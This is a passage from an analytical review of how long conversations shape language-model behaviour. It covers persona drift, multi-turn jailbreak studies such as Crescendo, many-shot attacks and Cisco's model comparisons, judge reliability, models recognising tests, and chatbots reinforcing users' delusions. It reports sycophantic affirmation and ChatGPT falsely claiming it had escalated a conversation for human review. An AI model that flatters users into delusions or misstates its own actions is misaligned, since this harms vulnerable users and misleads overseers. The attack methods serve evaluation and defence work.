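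Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, found that personas could fade within eight rounds. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a short program to score the answer, for example by how much of it was in French. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own prompt and started to follow its partner's.

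In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues tracked one attention head, one of the many units that each compute their own attention weights. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. They hypothesised that this decline causes the drift, but their measurements only showed that attention to the system prompt and adherence to the persona declined together. They also proposed a method called split-softmax, which boosts attention to the system prompt as the model runs. It gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than two alternatives.

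Luz de Araujo and colleagues accept part of this account, and think a growing history may dilute the character's description until the model falls back on habits it learned in training. They chose not to have two models talk to each other, because that mixes the effect of the conversation's length with the effect of the partner. This difference in method may explain why the 2024 model moved toward its partner's persona while theirs moved toward the default. But imitation can't fully explain the 2024 drift, since Li and colleagues also saw it when the partner had no assigned persona.

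Dilution cannot be the whole cause either. It depends on how much text there is, so it does not explain why a model drifts from its character faster in conversations about recipes and travel plans than in an interview of the same length.

### How one answer steers the next

The history also contains the model's own answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated their influence by changing a single word. The user asks whether chess is a sport, and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the history instead of letting the model choose it, using "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in an otherwise identical one. Any difference in the second answer therefore comes from that word, not from an opinion that shaped both answers.

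Armstrong ran 3,600 such pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups on 22 open-weight models. He measured the effect, called coupling, in log-odds:

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether chess is physically demanding with probability 80% after a first "Yes" and 50% after a first "No". The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the coupling, their difference, is 1.39. A negative coupling would mean that the first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely.

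To find out how the first answer has this effect, Armstrong subtracted the model's activations after "No" from its activations after "Yes" to get a direction for each question. When two questions had more similar directions, answering one shifted the other more strongly toward the same answer. The rank correlation between similarity and the strength of this effect was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. Similar wording did not fully explain this correlation.

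The directions for different questions also share a component. Removing this shared direction from the activations left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models. This is strong evidence that the models store something like "I said yes" along the shared direction and that later answers depend on it.

The way later answers use this signal varies much more. In small models, ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect, but in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40% of it. Instruction tuning also made the effect go in the opposite direction on more questions. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed the effect of the attention heads. An earlier answer therefore does not always make a model more consistent.

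Removing the shared direction might make a model answer each question without being influenced by the conversation history. The removal barely affected general language prediction in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models when the first token was left untouched. But it changed two models' answers to questions asked without any history, so in some cases it removes more than the history's influence.

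These results come from one-word answers in two-question conversations, mostly with the model posing as a survey respondent, so they do not show how influence builds up over a hundred rounds. If longer replies have a similar influence, they could help explain the difference between the two kinds of dialogue. In an interview, the earlier replies are in the character's voice, whereas over a run of recipes and itineraries they may sound more and more like the model's default voice.

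### When two models talk at length

When two models talk to each other, no person brings in new material, and each model's habits feed back through the other's replies. The best-known result is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in 2025. Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other, and these small increases added up over many turns.

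An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations by staging 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the remaining differences came mainly from how the models argued.

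When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies tended to fall in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Repeats of selected debates ended in similar regions, and different models still ended in different regions when both copies were neutral discussants. This suggests that the regions depend on the model rather than the debate format.

The study's separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. That distance already includes the spread of both sets, so the score cannot fall below 1, yet Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. All eight models they scored were above 1, but two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that.

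When different models debated, they moved toward each other's regions by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the debate itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A long conversation can therefore move a model to its own default or toward its partner's style, depending on what the partner contributes.

### A formula for tipping points

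In October 2026, press reports described a formula that predicts when a chatbot will switch from good answers to bad ones. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, the formula comes from an article in the journal *Patterns* by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University.

They had developed it through several preprints. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, blamed the tipping point on attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps", an idea close to the 2024 account of persona drift. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) instead described good and bad content as competing for the model's attention. The fullest set of tests is in Johnson and Huo (2026), *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, a preprint from May.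 Its main result is 18 correct predictions out of 19 across seven models. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports the same result for the journal article.

The formula has three variables, each a list of activations from a late layer of the model. C is the average over the conversation so far. B is the average over six phrases typical of a desirable answer, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average over six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The first step is to calculate

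x = C·(D − B)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. D − B is a direction found by subtraction, like the Assistant Axis, and x is positive when the conversation has more in common with the bad phrases than with the good ones. In that case the formula predicts bad content at once.

If x is negative, the reply starts well. It stays good if B·B is greater than B·D. If B·D is greater, good content itself draws the model toward bad content, and the switch comes after about n* steps:

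n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

For example, let B = (1, 1) and D = (2, 0.5), so that B·B = 2 and B·D = 2.5. A conversation at C = (2, 1) has x = 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, so the switch is immediate. A conversation at C = (0.5, 2) has x = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and n* = (−0.5)/(−0.5) × exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, so about two steps of good content come before the switch. C changes as a conversation continues, so the prediction must be recalculated.

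Johnson and Huo tested this on three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. They predicted whether bad content would appear at once or later, but not after how many steps. The formula was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 if two cases close to the boundary are excluded.

They compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is too easy a standard if most cases have the same outcome. A harder test would compare the formula with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome.

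The models were also very different from today's chatbots. All seven were older base models, such as GPT-2, that had not been trained as assistants, and six had fewer than half a billion parameters. For commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo matched general patterns in published safety tests to features of the formula. One such pattern is that harmful answers are more common on some subjects than others, but many other explanations would also predict this.

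They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from real conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The length of the conversation had no detectable effect on whether a reply was undesirable, with an odds ratio of 1.04 (1 means no effect). The strongest predictor was the share of earlier content that was undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable message from the user just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7.

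This supports the view that what a conversation contains matters more than how long it is. But the analysis used labels attached to the messages, not C, B and D, so it did not test the formula directly. It also cannot show that earlier replies caused later ones, because someone who keeps returning to the same false belief would produce much the same pattern even if the model's earlier replies had no effect. Armstrong's one-word changes are better evidence of causation, though only for short answers.

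The order of questions can also affect a model's answers. Europa Press reports that Johnson and Huo asked the same models about vaccines, harming people and self-harm in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The formula can explain this because each answer becomes part of C, but so can any theory in which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones.

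In a July follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) argue that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk", and that this affects how courts assess harm. The evidence is three questions put to old base models, which is weak support for a legal standard.

Johnson and Huo hope future phones will use such calculations as a built-in warning light. Someone would first have to write good and bad phrases for every subject the light should cover. Negation would also cause problems, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat" and produces similar activations. Johnson and Huo traced both disagreements in a sentence-by-sentence check to negation, so a chatbot that firmly denied a dangerous claim might set off the warning light.

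## Red-teaming over several turns

A long conversation without an attacker can make a role-playing model refuse more, because the model drifts back to its more cautious default. An attacker plans the conversation to make the model refuse less. Two attacks published in 2024 showed testers why testing single prompts was not enough. Crescendo (Russinovich and Salem, *Crescendo*, 2025) starts with harmless questions and moves toward a forbidden request in small steps that build on the model's replies. Many-shot jailbreaking puts the real request after a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

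Human testers got similar results. *M2S* (2025) notes that people working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on the HarmBench benchmark, against defences that automated single-prompt attacks beat less than 10% of the time. But the testers were experts who could adapt to each reply, so the gap reflects their skill as well as the number of turns.

### Fifteen models tested both ways

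In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Outsiders can use closed models but not download them. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models need extra protection.

In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts and gave one reply to each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, for example by rephrasing a refused request. This test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The models ran without the system prompts and content filters that finished products usually add. The table shows attack success rates for nine of the models.

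| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
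| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six, four Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%.

The 95% margin of error is at most 2.1 points for the single-turn rates and, if the attacks are independent, roughly 2 to 5 points for the multi-turn rates. But each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the effective sample size would be 97, the number of conversations, and GPT-5.4's margin would grow from about 4 points to 9. The order of the models between 11% and 16% is therefore uncertain, but the largest differences in the table are much too big to be due to chance.

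The two tests ranked the models differently. GPT-5.4 was among the safest on single prompts but had the sixth-highest multi-turn failure rate. Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of the single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found closer agreement between its own single-turn and multi-turn scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73, although one model still moved from sixth place to first.

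The Nova results suggest that Cisco's tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker with several turns can always begin with the single-turn prompt, so extra turns alone should not make a model harder to attack. The results more likely reflect differences in the test material. Cisco built its single-turn prompts around manipulation techniques and its multi-turn attacks around conversational strategies, and it sorted the two sets into different subjects. These differences may explain some of the change in ranking. Conley and Chang describe the study as comparative rather than causal.

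The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret, because the model and the tests stayed the same. Switching reasoning on in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn rate and lowered its single-turn rate by about 10 points. Customers who choose the faster mode may not know this. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the researchers found no mention of this effect in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. The result covers only one model, so other models may respond differently.

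The attacker's strategy affected the success rate much less than the choice of model did. Average success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play, but within each of the five strategies, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

### Extra attempts or accumulated context

A longer conversation gives an attacker both more context and more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the conversation itself weakens a model, researchers therefore have to allow the same number of attempts in single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

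Many comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks don't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of extra attempts. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, which the paper attributes to the attacker's ability to adapt. But if all requests were equally easy, five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ of the time, or about 88%. If 35% of requests always worked and the rest never did, five attempts would still succeed only 35% of the time. Repetition alone could produce any rate from 35% to 88%, so the comparison doesn't show how much the conversation added.

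The same arithmetic applies to Cisco's results. Ten independent attempts at GPT-5.4's single-turn rate would have about a 24% chance of at least one success, and seven at Gemini 3 Pro's would have about a 75% chance. Both figures are close to the measured multi-turn rates. Conley and Chang do not say how many turns each attack could use, so repetition might explain much of the increase over single-turn rates or only a little.

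Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in research on single-turn attacks too. One study had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it had allowed 392 responses per request to its own method and only one to the rival. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests weren't really harmful, but a new attack should have to do better than plain repetition.

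One remedy is to score only the final reply, as *SEMA-Auto* (2026) does, so that a conversation counts as one attempt whatever its length. This makes attacks easier to compare, but it can understate the danger to the public. If a model gives away a dangerous detail at turn 3 and refuses at turn 5, the last turn, the conversation is scored as a refusal even though the user already has the detail.

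### The same request after different histories

A more direct way to isolate the effect of context is to keep the last message the same and change what comes before it. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did this by testing eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 real cybersecurity questions that could help either defenders or attackers. Each model saw each question alone, after a history in which the assistant had refused it twice, and after one in which the assistant had agreed twice. The researchers wrote these earlier answers themselves.

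The models gave full help in 75.3% of cases with no history, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. The refusals changed the rate about three times as much as the acceptances did. In a follow-up with 20 questions, models gave full help in 42% of cases after a refusal, 68% after agreeing to something unrelated and 77% after agreeing to the same request, so the earlier acceptance did not have to concern the same question. The number of attempts was equal, so the history must have caused the differences. Armstrong's one-word changes showed that earlier answers influenced later ones in a similar way.

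Context can also make a model more careful. In a second experiment with 75 requests, the conversation first worked through the task in smaller steps. The share of replies giving full help fell from 74.2% with no history to 57.2%, and it fell in six of the eight models. Among replies that changed from full help to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of replies that remained fully helpful. The models may have detected where the conversation was heading. They also became less helpful with harmless requests, giving full help in 180 of 200 cases instead of 199. But Yang and colleagues fixed these dialogues in advance, and an attacker who adapts to each reply might succeed more often.

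Two other studies also made nearly equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attempts. One of them, *APort Vault* (2026), tested AI agents that authorise payments. In one family of attacks, successes rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn ones. Success rates for the other six families barely changed. For example, false claims of authority succeeded 5 times in 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn ones. Nearly all of the gain came from one technique, which an average over all the attacks would have hidden.

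*MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per request in each format and found that conversations exposed more failures than single-turn prompts. However, a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts, so its quality may explain part of the gap. Together, these studies show that context has an effect of its own, but they do not support a general rule that more turns make a model less safe.

### The refusal signal inside a model

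*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang et al., ICML 2026) examines why models fail in planned conversations. It covers five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3. Within seven turns, the models gave an answer with the worst possible safety score for 74% to 96% of the harmful requests. These rates are weak evidence about current models, but the paper's experiments on causes, run on the smaller Llama 3 model, are still useful.

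The conversations used a professional role as their setting. Removing that role lowered the model's failure rate by 17.8 points, from 94%. Removing the dialogue history, so that the model received each message as if it were the first, lowered it by 25.5 points. The model therefore still failed on more than two thirds of the requests without the history, so repeated single attempts with carefully prepared messages were enough to produce most of the failures. This weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that the failures fundamentally depend on accumulated history.

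They also kept the final request fixed and edited the earlier turns. Reordering those turns made the model comply less often, and so did inserting a refusal. As in the cybersecurity study, a refusal in the history seems to make further refusals more likely.

They measured the model's activations along the "refusal direction", which other researchers had found by comparing how models process harmful and harmless requests. A high value means the model is close to refusing. At the last layer, the value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the planned conversation, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

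Almost all of the fall came at the first turn, so "gradual erosion" describes this case poorly. The fall resembles the sudden drop along the Assistant Axis when a simulated user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The first turn was also worded differently from the plain request, so the wording, rather than the role, could explain part of the fall.

Li and colleagues suggest two warning signs for defenders. The first is a professional persona combined with a softened version of a sensitive request in the opening one or two turns. The second is a steady fall in refusal-related activations while the role's influence on the model's internal representations grows. They advise against using the refusal signal alone, because it is also low in ordinary technical discussions and creative writing, but they say harmless conversations do not show both changes together. Before relying on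 these signs, a developer would need to know how often they flag real nurses, chemists and security engineers, who also have professional roles and ask sensitive questions.

### Turn budgets and judges

Even when two studies both use multi-turn attacks, they often allow different numbers of turns and retries. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much this matters by running five published attacks under the same conditions. With a large budget, each attack could use up to 50 interactions with the model. With a small one, it could use 10 and could not start again after failing. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 on 159 harmful requests were:

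| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from the weakest of the five attacks under the original conditions to the second strongest under the strictest. FITD fell from second place to last, mainly because its own judge was lenient. The three-judge rule may reject some real successes, so the last two columns are probably better for comparing attacks than for estimating how dangerous they really are.

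Two papers propose ways to report attack budgets more fully. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing several budgets before the test and reporting the success rate at each. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how soon an attack first succeeds within a fixed number of strategies and turns. Either method would show whether a model fails at once or only after a long attack.

A large budget also makes a judge's mistakes more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and a model gives ten replies in each conversation, all harmless. If any flagged reply counts as a successful attack and the errors are independent, the model will appear to fail in about 18% of conversations.

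This happens in practice with attacks that generate many responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had called harmful and agreed on only 1,437. On a balanced sample, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The study did not test long conversations, but false alarms could accumulate in the same way when a judge scores every turn.

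Judges can also miss real harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. When three general chat models flagged an answer, they were right about as often, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers.

Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

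measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models with a true rate of 50%. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model's replies, the measured rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second's, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the second model looks safer.

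The same thing could happen between single-turn and multi-turn tests, because a reply late in a conversation may be harder to judge than a reply to one prompt. Conley and Chang took their success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they do not report error rates for each model or type of test.

### Simulated users and models that recognise a test

Human testers are expensive, so most large multi-turn tests use a language model as the attacker or user. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, gives its simulated user a personality, a scenario and an instruction to press on one particular safety problem. The companion sees only its own character description and the conversation. The researchers generated 1,300 separate dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. Using separate dialogues avoids judging a long dialogue by its opening turns, but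 longer dialogues still contain more replies that could be unsafe.

As in *The Assistant Axis*, the simulated user presses harder than most people would, so the rates do not estimate how often real customers receive unsafe replies. The rates could also understate the risk from skilled attackers, because the simulated attacker may give up on an approach that a skilled attacker could make work.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes evidence that leading models can often tell tests from real use, and that some models reason about how to respond. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this awareness weakens the evidence from safety tests and becomes harder to detect as models get better at hiding it.

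The problem is less serious when a model refuses a jailbreak test because the messages look like an attack, since it should also refuse a real attacker who sends the same messages. The result is misleading when the model reacts to something that only the test contains, such as an artificial scenario or a user who never talks like a person, and the measured rate of successful attacks may then be too low. Hiding the test instructions from the model, as *CompanionSafe* does, removes one clue, but there can still be others in the conversation.

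### How institutes and laboratories test now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before and after release. It shares its findings with developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities. Other groups can run similar tests with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, which supports conversations of several turns and grading by model judges.

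In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, explains that it searches for "universal jailbreaks", reusable methods that get a model to help throughout a harmful process requiring many interactions. Davies reported that the team had succeeded against every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

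In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. This figure and the earlier seven-hour result may concern different kinds of misuse, so comparing them doesn't show that progress has stopped. Hours of expert work give a better idea of the effort an attack takes than a success rate does, but they depend on the experts. A less experienced team might need days or never succeed.

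Laboratories run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to attack their filters, and they also automate the search for failures. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Google DeepMind to write the user's messages, rewarding it when the tested model failed. With a few thousand queries, it reached average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks, including jailbreaking. Fixed conversations from existing benchmarks exposed few failures or none.

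One of those benchmarks dates from February 2024 and tests, among other things, whether a model takes back a correct answer when the user objects. Models released within a year made almost no mistakes on its fixed conversations, but the trained attacker still found failures in them. A good score on an old multi-turn test may therefore only mean that the test is out of date. The trained attacker's rates come from a determined search for failures, so they don't measure how often models fail in normal use.

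The nonprofit FAR.AI tests how well models resist publicly known jailbreak methods. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined such methods in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways chosen by experts. In July 2026, they tested the combinations on four leading models, using requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

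| Model | Random search (of 1,000) | Expert-guided (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 1,000 random attempts on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Some attempts included follow-up messages, but the researchers wrote these in advance and excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The results therefore show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstand common, ready-made methods, but not how long they would resist a team like Davies's.

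## Conversations that reinforce a user's delusions

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over roughly three weeks in May 2025, producing transcripts of more than a million words. As Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. Unlike a red-teamer, who tries to make a model fail, Brooks wanted ChatGPT to be right and kept asking whether it was.

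### How Brooks's story grew

Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe the case of Brooks, who first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments and came to believe that one of his ideas was a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he asked whether it was real, the chatbot reassured him more than fifty times.

Brooks asked for confirmation from the same model that had already reassured him many times. A model's earlier answers influence its later ones, so its confirmations were not an independent check.

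Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he describes how the story spread beyond mathematics to include critical weaknesses in the internet and signals from Brooks's future self, which supposedly proved that he could not die. Brooks later told OpenAI that ChatGPT had also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and to warn the US National Security Agency about the weaknesses.

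Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and a few hours later it said that the session had several critical flags and was awaiting human review. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic filters have flagged a conversation. Adler told Nolan that ChatGPT made the claims so insistently that he had wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left.

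Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account fits this well. In most stories, a responsible assistant passes on a serious complaint, so a claim to have done so is a plausible continuation even if the software cannot pass anything on.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact and offering the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. The second gave general advice about AI errors, and a third attempt was no more successful.

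### What the safety classifiers flagged

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had developed classifiers that detect sycophancy and related behaviour, and released them as part of research with MIT. Adler ran these classifiers on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and they labelled more than 85% as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness, as Landymore reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

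Adler argues that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to anything that would act on it. Landymore notes more cautiously that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifiers flag messages in ordinary chats. A classifier for agreement may also flag many messages in a cheerful conversation about wedding plans, so a company would need that baseline before using it as an alarm. Hundreds of flags in a row would probably be a better signal than a single flag.

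### Nineteen users' chat logs

One transcript can't show whether other cases follow the same pattern. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants.

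The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted the message from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

| What the message does | Share |
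|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The paper's headline figure is that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (the introduction gives more than 80%). That figure includes restating what the user said, which therapists and good listeners also do, so the 37.5% figure for grand significance is more worrying.

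To check the model's coding, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with their majority label 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The researchers' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.613. Agreement varied between codes. It was just 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, as happened when Brooks asked for a report, so the figures for that code are very unreliable.

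Romantic and metaphysical themes recurred throughout the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The study does not show whether the chatbot's affection kept people talking or whether people who were already deeply involved drew out more of it.

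In one log, the user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. This is an example of the fourth kind of input described at the start, a story that builds up over turns, but here the user also came to mistake part of the story for reality.

The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. After the 69 confirmed messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After the 82 confirmed messages about harming others, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

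These rates do not apply to chatbot users in general, because the researchers recruited participants through a support group, media coverage and word of mouth, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show which features distinguish the conversations that went wrong from harmless ones.

### Reinforcing a belief and causing an illness

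Some of the most prominent cases are known mainly through lawsuits. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI, whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide. According to OpenAI, a court has since coordinated multiple mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove, so a transcript is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote. But even a complete transcript doesn't show what the user would have believed without the chatbot.

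Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is broader and can also involve hallucinations and disordered thought. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) says the emerging cases mostly involve delusions without those other symptoms, and prefers the term "AI-associated delusions". Some of the people affected already had a psychotic or mood disorder, were using stimulants, or were isolated or short of sleep. Others, like Brooks, had no psychiatric history.

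A chatbot could make an existing delusion worse, help turn an odd idea into a firm belief, or just be what someone talks to while becoming ill for other reasons. Dohnány and co-authors argue that chatbots' agreeableness and users' own biases can form a loop in which chatbot and user strengthen each other's commitment to a belief. Their simulations show that such a loop is possible, but not how often it happens to people. Moore told Harrison Dupré (2026), for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

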